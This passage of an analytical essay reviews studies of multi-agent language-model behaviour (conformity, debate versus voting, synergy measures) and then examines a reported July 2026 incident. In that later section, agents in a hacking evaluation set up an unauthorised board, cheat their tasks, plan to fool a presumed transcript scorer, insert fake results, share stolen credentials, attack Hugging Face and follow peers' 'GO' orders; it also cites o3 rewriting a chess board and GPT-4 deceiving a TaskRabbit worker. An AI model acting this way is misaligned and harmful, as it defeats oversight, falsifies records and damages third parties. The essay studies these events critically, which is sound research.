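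In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls following the majority "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Dolan also describes a follow-up study in which a few stubborn agents pushed groups of 50 into positions that the models would not normally favour. The other agents kept to the new position after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. An agreement that outlasts its original cause because each agent sees the others holding to it is quite close to a convention, and the study also shows that a convention can be bad.

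### Warnings on Moltbook

All these experiments involve agents matching one another, which is the easier half of the subject. The evidence on norms comes mostly from Moltbook. The claim that agents there enforced norms goes back to *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* by Manik and Wang (2026). They studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and concluded that agents selectively challenged risky instructions. They present this as early evidence of "emergent normative behavior".

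Manik and Wang found that norm-enforcing comments made up a larger share of the responses to "action-inducing" posts than to other posts. They call the difference significant but don't describe a statistical test. They also used keywords to identify both the posts and the comments. A post counted as action-inducing if it contained one cue such as "do", "use", "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. "You should do what you love" would qualify. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this", so "Risky, but I love it" could qualify.

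Even if the keywords had worked perfectly, finding that agents warned one another more often about instructions than about other things would not establish a norm, because developers train language models to warn people about unsafe commands. An agent that had read nothing else on Moltbook would probably object to a posted command that would send a password file to a stranger. It would also object more to posts containing commands than to poems, because poems contain less to object to. To separate a norm from trained caution, one could show the same posts to fresh copies of the models outside Moltbook. If those copies warned just as often, the community would have added nothing. The case for a norm would be stronger if agents warned more often after seeing others do so, or cited a rule peculiar to their community.

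*MoltNet* has somewhat better evidence on that last point because it covers complaints about something specific to the site, the token-trading posts known as "mbc-20". Agents in several communities objected to these posts, and general safety training seems less likely to explain those objections. But the complaints don't appear to have driven the posts away. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated token posts made up 64.1% of everything in Moltbook's largest community. On 14 February the site's operators told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion there. The daily number of token posts fell by 83%, but total posting also fell, so their share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it was 53.1% in the week after 25 February. Many of these posts followed a fixed template, and the programs that produced them may never have read a complaint.

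In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, the most direct study of whether objections had any effect, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. They searched for replies that challenged an earlier comment, with phrases such as "source?" or "that's wrong". The challenged author came back to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The author returned, continued the exchange and dealt with the substance of the challenge in only 4 of 1,005 Moltbook cases.

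The search was less precise on Moltbook, where 22% of the replies it flagged were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this narrows one of the main gaps, how often a challenge drew any reply, from about 33-fold to 11-fold. The gap also isn't specific to norms, since Moltbook authors hardly ever returned to a discussion, whether or not anyone had challenged them. Even on Reddit, a challenge brought authors back only 6.1 percentage points more often than an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread.

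Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models can respond to criticism. They gave four models the same challenges and varied whether the model could see the text, received a notification and had more than one turn. GPT-5.4 produced signs of a correction or clarification in 40.9% of cases when it saw the challenge (coincidentally the same figure as for Reddit authors returning). This fell to 7.8% when it saw no text and 7.3% when it saw a comment of the same length on a related topic that didn't challenge anything, so the model was reacting to the disagreement itself. Agents on Moltbook may have ignored objections largely because their scaffolds seldom showed them the objections, and the same agents might sustain a norm on a site where they saw them.

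A warning can also work without a reply. The agent that receives it might stop posting risky commands, or other readers might decide not to run them. Li and colleagues' measures were too broad to detect such a change, and Manik and Wang had no record of whether any agent carried out an instruction. An experimenter could test whether warnings deter readers by posting a harmless command that reports each time an agent runs it, and showing the warnings underneath to only half of the agents that read the post.

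## Claims about collective intelligence

Five agents can do better than one without exchanging any messages. So if five agents discuss whether documents in an archive are genuine, and the group is right more often than any one of them would be alone, the result can look like collective intelligence even if the discussion contributed nothing.

### What a group can do without interacting

Suppose each of the five agents has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%. The chance of four is about 36% and of five about 17%, so the vote is right about 84% of the time. If the agents discussed each document first and the group was then right 80% of the time, it would do better than any single agent but worse than a majority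 vote without discussion.

The 84% figure depends on independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every agent always answers the easier half of the questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each question in the harder half. Each agent still averages 70%, but the majority vote is right on only 32% of the harder questions, or about 66% overall. Researchers therefore have to measure the vote's accuracy for the agents they are studying. They call the method self-consistency when the votes are repeated answers from one model.

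A group should also beat a single agent that is given the group's whole budget and can use it to think for longer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) counts what a debate consumes and shows that making budgets equal is harder than it sounds. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and suppose the question and each answer are the same length. The debate takes ten calls to the model. But each agent also reads four answers by others in the second round, so the debate uses as much text, counting both reading and writing, as 20 separate answers. A vote among ten answers would match the debate in calls but use only half as much text.

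Researchers can judge whether communication helped even if a debate and a vote didn't use exactly the same amount of the resource being compared. If the vote used no more than the debate and did at least as well, the results show no benefit from communication. If the debate did better, researchers can credit communication only if the vote used at least as much of that resource.

### Debating and voting

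In an unusually clean comparison, *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested several debate designs with five agents against a vote on five first answers, with no debate. The vote takes less computation because the debate begins by producing those same answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, debate in which every agent saw all the others' answers was right 71.5% of the time, and the vote was right 74.7% of the time. Someone who compared the debate only with a single agent would have reported a gain of 4.5 points, even though the agents would have done about 3 points better by voting without discussion.

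A simple model shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 20% of those with the right answer abandon it. If 70% of agents start out right, the round corrects 9% of all agents (0.3 × 0.3) and misleads 14% (0.7 × 0.2), so accuracy falls to 65%. If only half start out right, the same round raises accuracy to 55%. Accuracy stays the same if 60% start out right (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2)). The model leaves out the fact that real agents are more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with them, but it shows why the same switching rates could help weak agents and harm strong ones.

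Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of agents beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or similar baseline. In 53 of these, the group's advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline. Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, groups were 4.2 points worse on average. Groups did worse on average in eight of the studies and better in one, which the audit puts in a separate category.

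*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments, with 23 small open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the researchers compared the debate with a vote among nine independent answers. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
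| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference between debate and voting on common-sense questions is statistically significant, and it favours voting. The debates also used 3.4 times as much text in total, mostly because the agents had to read one another's answers. Teams of three different models scored about one point lower than votes among the same models.

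A reader of the debate transcripts would be right to say that the agents corrected one another. Agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and mixed teams overturned 63.7% of first-round majorities that were wrong. But voting on the same number of answers was at least similarly accurate, so the corrections are not evidence that the group could do something its members could not.

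Ferreira and colleagues also nearly underrated debate, because some transcripts had outgrown the models' context windows and the software gave no warning. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before they fixed this, and about equal to it afterwards.

Debate sometimes beats voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o inferred product attributes that listings did not state. With ten calls for each method, debate was right 87.91% of the time and voting 86.69%. Debaters probably processed more text, though, because they read each other's answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

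In theory, teams should gain little on questions like these, because when every agent has the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a related argument about agents that pass along summaries. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the full text does, so a single agent that made perfect use of the full text would do at least as well as any team. But real models don't make perfect use of long texts, and messages may help them work out something implicit in the evidence, so the argument doesn't prove that teams must do worse.

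Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same allowance of tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating teams averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%. With 500, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating teams 38.0%. At every allowance above 100, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Single agents and teams didn't always use the same amount of reasoning, because single Gemini agents tended to stop well short of their allowance while teams produced more reasoning over several calls.

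### Teams that divide the work

Debaters all attempt the same question, but many teams of agents split a job into parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested one single-agent design and four team designs on longer tasks, using GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The table shows only the best team design for each task, which somewhat favors the teams in the comparison.

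| Task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Across four designs and six tasks, the average change was −0.3%. Examples from the records may explain why results varied so much. A single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so two of its three agents did nothing useful. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, and a coordinating agent combined their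 findings.

The financial result is the best evidence for teams, but roughly 20 points of the 28-point gain appeared without the agents exchanging messages. In one design, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. That design raised the success rate by 57% over the single agent, to about 55%. Teams also did more work, which may explain part of the remaining gain. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the study matched the maximum number of steps but did not describe enforcing a token limit for each task. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, and teams with a coordinator took 27.7.

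Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi tested this in customer service, with a language model playing the customer. In their teams, one agent talked to the customer and planned, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. A team could write up to four times as much text as a fairly long single-agent run. Teams did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service domain that passed the study's technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In two combinations, the single agent was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that teams would do better. They did worse, by 13 and 22 points.

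These teams were seriously handicapped, however, because the planning agent could not see how the database tools worked. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. The researchers tried a fix on a few tasks but did not repeat the full experiment with the fix in place. Their result shows how badly a plausible-looking team can perform, but it is weaker evidence about teams without these faults.

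Other comparisons also favour the single agent or the vote. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored 1.5 points above a single agent with the same number of calls, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). With two to three times the computing, the team only matched the single agent. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six programs that design teams automatically. These teams mostly lost to a vote among five answers, at up to ten times the cost. They did clearly better on a set of very hard maths questions when they ran on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra computing could explain this, since the budgets were unequal, but it may also be that only strong models benefit from working in a team.

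Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a team by hand for a task that divides naturally. The agents had to search tables of share prices for the dates on which various investors could have reached a profit target. Ordinary code gave each investor's case to a separate chain of agents and then compared the results. This team gave better value than the vote with every model tested except GPT-4o. Part of the advantage came from the code, which made the comparison without error. The team shows that a group of agents can be worth building, but it is not an example of emergence, because the designers chose the entire division of labour.

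Most of the models in these studies were small or dated from 2025, and current models may work together better. Comparisons at equal cost also leave out other things that matter to users. A team working in parallel may finish sooner, and an organisation may have reasons not to give one agent access to everything.

### Information that only the group has

Members of a group have most to gain from communicating when they hold different evidence. Suppose Pell and Oriel each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the results differ. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the answer is the XOR of the two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). Neither person can do better than guess from their own coin, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but they can answer with certainty once they share their results.

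Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Each coin alone has zero bits of mutual information with the answer, but the two together have one bit.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call this kind of information synergistic. If Pell and Oriel had both watched the same coin, their information about it would be redundant, and if only Pell had watched, it would be unique to Pell. Information decomposition divides what a group's members jointly reveal about a target into these components.

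A team can show synergy without being better than one agent, since an agent that saw both coins could answer the question by itself. Agents given separate pieces of evidence may also fail to combine them. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a four-choice problem among debating agents, they did worse than random guessing and worse than a placebo group whose messages had mismatched content. They still did better than agents that had a smaller budget and never communicated, and that comparison alone might suggest successful teamwork.

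### A test for the whole group

The test that Riedl uses asks whether a group-level signal predicts its own future better than the members do separately. The signal, V, could be the group's total error. Each member's state, Xₖ, could be its latest guess. The score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The score is the mutual information between the group signal now and in the next round, minus the sum of the mutual information between each member's current state and the group signal in the next round. A positive score means that the current group signal contains more information about the next one than the total obtained by measuring each member separately.

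For example, let two agents each choose 0 or 1 in every round, and let V be the XOR of their choices. Suppose each agent's choices look random, but V reliably alternates between 0 and 1. V in one round then determines V in the next, so the first term is one bit. Neither agent's choice alone predicts the next V, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents alternate between 0 and 1 in step, and V is their shared choice. V still predicts the next V perfectly, but so does each agent's choice, and the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. With ten such agents it would be −9. The test subtracts redundant information once for every member that has it, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy elsewhere in the group.

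### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied the test to a guessing game. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses, exchange messages or know how many agents are playing.

Identical agents would get stuck. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all then guess 14, the total is 140, which is too high. To reach 137, some agents have to guess differently from others, and nobody can tell them which ones.

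Each of the three randomly assigned conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

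Patterns over time can produce misleading scores, so Riedl compared the results with several null models, versions of the data in which coordination is absent or disrupted. One swapped guesses among agents within each round, which left the group's total unchanged but removed any lasting roles. Another shuffled short blocks of rounds to disrupt longer-term coordination. A third used simulated agents that searched for the midpoint without considering the other agents.

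After correction, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence was strongest in the plain condition (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest in the condition with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.02). The result depends on pooling many groups, because only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance.

The instruction had a much clearer effect on another measure, how well the current guesses of three agents jointly predict the group's next error. These predictions were no better than chance in the plain and persona conditions. With the instruction, they were far better (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), and more groups had agents that consistently behaved differently from one another. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into a coordinated group. However, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better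 than those of the best pair among them, so the coordination appears to have been shared alignment rather than a more complex arrangement among three or more agents.

The designer had asked the agents in the prompt to complement one another, which accounts for some of this result. The prompt did not determine which agents would guess high or low, so those differences had to come from the personas, chance and the agents' reactions to shared feedback.

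Another check shows how much the findings depend on the null model. It measures synergy between pairs of agents, with guesses sorted into three levels instead of the two in the main analysis. Low p-values in the table are evidence of synergy.

| What the correction removes | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
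| What separate midpoint searches would produce | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two corrections lead to opposite conclusions about which groups have synergy. Riedl prefers the second because it removes everything each agent would do by following the feedback on its own. That makes it more relevant to a claim about coordination, but an effect that appears or disappears depending on the correction needs to be repeated on other tasks.

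The coordination also brought no clear practical benefit. Success rates for GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, groups succeeded 60% of the time in the plain condition, 75% with personas and 71% with the added instruction. With the reasoning model Qwen3, the rates were 51%, 71% and 58%. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in loops about what the others might be doing until they were prompted to repeat their last guess. For GPT-4.1, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

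These records contain no messages, so an observer who looks for them might miss the coordination. A reader of the agents' private reasoning could make the opposite mistake and infer coordination from the reasoning alone. One agent wrote, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10", as if it were working with a team. It had no way to tell the others its plan, and only their guesses could show whether any of them had flanked it.

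### Should emergence mean synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They object that people use "synergy" for any gain over a single agent, even when members have simply added separate contributions. A system can fail to meet an information-based criterion, so others can dispute a claim of emergence.

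They acknowledge that it also requires choices the theory doesn't settle. Someone studying Pell's board could take V to be the share of replies with sources, the number of errors in the archive or the number of posts per day. Each might give a different score, and only the number of errors measures the archive's accuracy. The researcher also has to decide how far ahead to predict, and whether the parts are agents, pairs of agents or something else.

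Even the definition of synergy is unsettled. Suppose the answer is the AND of the two bits instead of the XOR, so it is 1 only when both coins are heads. One common measure treats the smaller of the two coins' separate contributions as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another counts only information that could be revealed about the answer without revealing anything about either coin, and gives 0.31 bits.

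Short records also tend to inflate estimates of synergy, because two unrelated series of guesses will often appear related over a dozen rounds. Comparing the estimate with one from shuffled data helps, provided the shuffling removes coordination and preserves other patterns.

Tests on pairs can miss synergy entirely. If Pell, Oriel and Sable each toss a coin and the target is the XOR of all three results, knowing any two results doesn't help predict the target, although it can be computed exactly from all three. The number of components in a full decomposition grows so quickly with group size that measuring them all becomes impractical with six or more members, so researchers studying larger groups usually rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores.

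A group can also have synergy that achieves nothing. The plain groups in the guessing game had positive synergy scores but little useful coordination. Riedl notes that even very simple systems can have synergy, and that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought or consciousness.

Groups can also have emergent patterns without synergy. Once every agent in the naming game settled on the letter M, the group's choice never changed. With nothing left to predict, the synergy score would be zero, even though the agents had arrived at M by interacting.

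## Claims about shared goals in the Hugging Face incident

The strongest claim about a group of agents is that it pursues an aim. People make a similar claim about a single model when they say it is scheming, which usually means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, and its warning applies at least as well to claims about groups.

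### The ape-language comparison

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had invented a phrase for it. But she might have been signing separately for the water and the bird.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim. He documented Nim's sessions and counted the signs, while others had mostly written down only the best ones. The videos showed that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

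Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Much of it relies on anecdotes and lacks control conditions, and there is no clear theory of what would count as evidence. Researchers also describe their results in words like "pretending" and "willing", which assume a good deal about what happens inside the model. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

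They also point out that a sinister setting can make an ordinary result look alarming. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between them. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down may likewise only be responding to conflicting instructions.

One reply is that animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating animals' minds. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how behaviourists avoided explaining animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions. Fear of anthropomorphism made scientists too slow to see the complex cognition that later researchers found in apes, crows, octopuses and even honey bees.

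Another reply is that one authentic case is enough to show that a behaviour can happen, even without a control group. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept some of the findings, including that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program.

Many of the studies they criticise used fictional scenarios that researchers wrote to elicit misbehaviour from a model. The Hugging Face incident is a stronger case because nobody designed it to produce coordination and the agents left a very large record of what they did.

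### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended every agent to work alone.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the data. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this, and estimate it affects 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and they improvised a message board.

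*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached parts of its internal systems. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

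The attack grew out of the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, which they got from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a shortcut to the hidden data for any task. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the supposed scorer worked and how to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about it.

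### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published passages are paraphrases.

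The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could not read them all. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked. The same model had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators worry that its analysis made the agents in the incident seem less deceptive and better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out that the model had lied.

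On their third visit, the investigators had much better evidence that the record was complete. On the second, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, and these contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third, OpenAI used a simple search to collect every transcript that mentioned the board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Readers of the report still see only selected passages, but the investigators chose them from this fuller set of transcripts.

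Agents had inserted fake results into at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed more convincing ones.

The investigators also read too much into some evidence and missed other evidence. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared all over the board, meant the first phase of a large collective project. It was actually an agent's name, taken from the program the agent had to attack. Their early search for deception missed all the fake results, which they discovered only near the end.

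### Sorting the findings

The findings rest on several kinds of evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and logs | An agent posted stolen credentials and other agents used them | Some records are missing or fake |
| Counts by a classifier | 97 of 100 agents wanted information about the scorer | A language model did the counting, with little checking |
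| Quoted reasoning | "We should obey collective" | Someone chose the quotation, and it may not give the real cause |
| Interpretation | The agents were altruistic | Other explanations may fit the same actions |

The logs alone show that the agents influenced one another. In the earlier example of secret coordination, Pell sent Oriel a random ten-digit number, which Oriel used to open a locked file. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a very similar case, in which one agent posted a stolen credential on the board and a separate run later used that credential, which it could not have guessed.

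The logs also show a practice spreading. On 9 July an agent created a personal inbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first, and other agents used it. These two agents probably had the same idea because they ran on the same model or a similar one. The next day another agent looked at an inbox that wasn't its own and copied the idea.

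The counts are less reliable. The figure of 700 attackers comes from a language model that sorted passages into categories. The investigators also had an AI agent list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and each agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
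| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nobody had time to check these labels carefully, and other counts in the investigation varied greatly with the definition used. A strict classifier flagged about 20% of agents as interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser classifiers flagged around 50%. Errors of that size probably wouldn't close the gap between 97 and 21, but they could change the ranking of the motives near the bottom of the table.

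### What reasoning text can show

The quotations come from text in which the models worked through a problem before acting. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such text is a direct record of an agent's motives. They describe experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model often didn't mention the hint.

There is some reason to take the text seriously in this case. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, yet they wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so they were probably not trying to mislead the scorer. That makes the text more candid than a message written for an audience, although it can still be wrong about causes.

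In an AI-assisted essay on the incident, the writer Venkatesh Rao suggests changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the agent then acted differently, the text would be part of what causes its behaviour, whereas no change would suggest that the text has little effect. Rao also cites a case from OpenAI's report that is close to such a test. An agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. The message seems to have changed its decision, though we can't know what it would have done otherwise.

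Rao adds that a belief can guide behaviour and still be false. The agents' theory about the scorer was wrong, but they organised several days of work around it. Similarly, "collective" might help agents decide what to do next even if it doesn't describe the group accurately.

It also matters whether an agent did what it said it would do. Probably the most striking line in the investigation, "We should obey collective," came from an agent that had promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task. The agent then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. When another agent pressed it to keep its promise, the first agent wrote "We'll honor." The investigators could not say for certain whether it ran the experiment.

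### A collective with its own aims

The most ambitious reading is that the agents became a single collective that wanted something. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) makes the best case for treating the group as a unit, which he calls "the Board". He argues that the agents' interactions produced a social order that then constrained them.

Good evidence supports this part of his argument. The agent that started the main board, PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While that successor was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to it. Agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent asked the board for permission to email a real person, another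 vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. On Moltbook, by contrast, agents hardly ever responded when another agent challenged them.

The rules often failed, though. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. Others ignored holds or changed files that someone else was using. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The agents may still have had norms, but these lapses don't suggest a single mind.

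Grinbaum doesn't claim that the Board had a mind or met the usual philosophical standards for a group agent. He notes that it had no stable membership and no single procedure for making decisions. His evidence shows that the group had authority over its members, but not that it had an aim they lacked. Fooling the scorer would have helped nearly every agent with an impossible task, so these agents had a reason to want it before joining the group.

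The board's history also suggests that the cooperation came from the models. Agents had used an earlier board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the software. Within two days, new agents had built two more boards, apparently independently and about five hours apart. They could not have been continuing the old group's plans from its messages, because those had been erased. OpenAI's report says the research model was in training at a time when agents were already using an unauthorised board, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. If many copies had learned this habit in training, that would explain why boards kept appearing.

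### Similar tasks and a habit of helping

On a more modest reading, the agents had similar assignments, ran into the same obstacle and found one another's information useful. OpenAI takes this view, describing the incident as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Eryk Salvaggio's Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* goes further and describes the 1,200 agents as essentially one model run 1,200 times. It reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Copies of a model given the same kind of unsolvable problem are likely to come up with similar plans.

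This reading fits the list of motives well, but similarity between the agents can't explain how one came to use a password that another had stolen, or why they took on different parts of a job. Salvaggio reasonably avoids attributing a mind to the group by calling it a "stochastic flock", but members of a flock do respond to one another.

It is also unclear why an agent that cared only about its own task would take risks for others. Suppose Pell has a 10% chance of passing its task. Running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. If Pell cares only about its own task, it should refuse, because it would give up 0.1 expected passes for nothing. If it values every agent's success equally, it should accept, because the others would gain one expected pass in total. But if Pell has no chance of passing, it loses nothing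 by running the experiment, so we learn very little about its aims if it agrees.

Most of the supposed sacrifices were closer to this last case. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a cheat's answer. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because it estimated a more than 10% risk to its own task.

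A better test would be an agent with a lot to lose. The investigators found one that still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed after deciding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The investigators learned of this case too late to find out what happened.

Even so, pure self-interest doesn't fit the record. Agents often shared discoveries that could not help them, and some left notes for others as their runs were ending. The investigators saw no sign of agents taking advantage of the group's work while contributing nothing. Some experiments also seem to have cut agents' runs short. During one series of risky tests, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours, although the investigators did not confirm that the tests were the cause.

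The most likely explanation is therefore that the agents had parallel goals and a general tendency to help their peers. The investigators also mention that the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions and be helpful, so an agent might have complied with a clear request from a peer because of this training alone.

### A security failure told as a story

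Other observers think the attention to the agents' society distracts from an ordinary security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasise the warnings that OpenAI missed.

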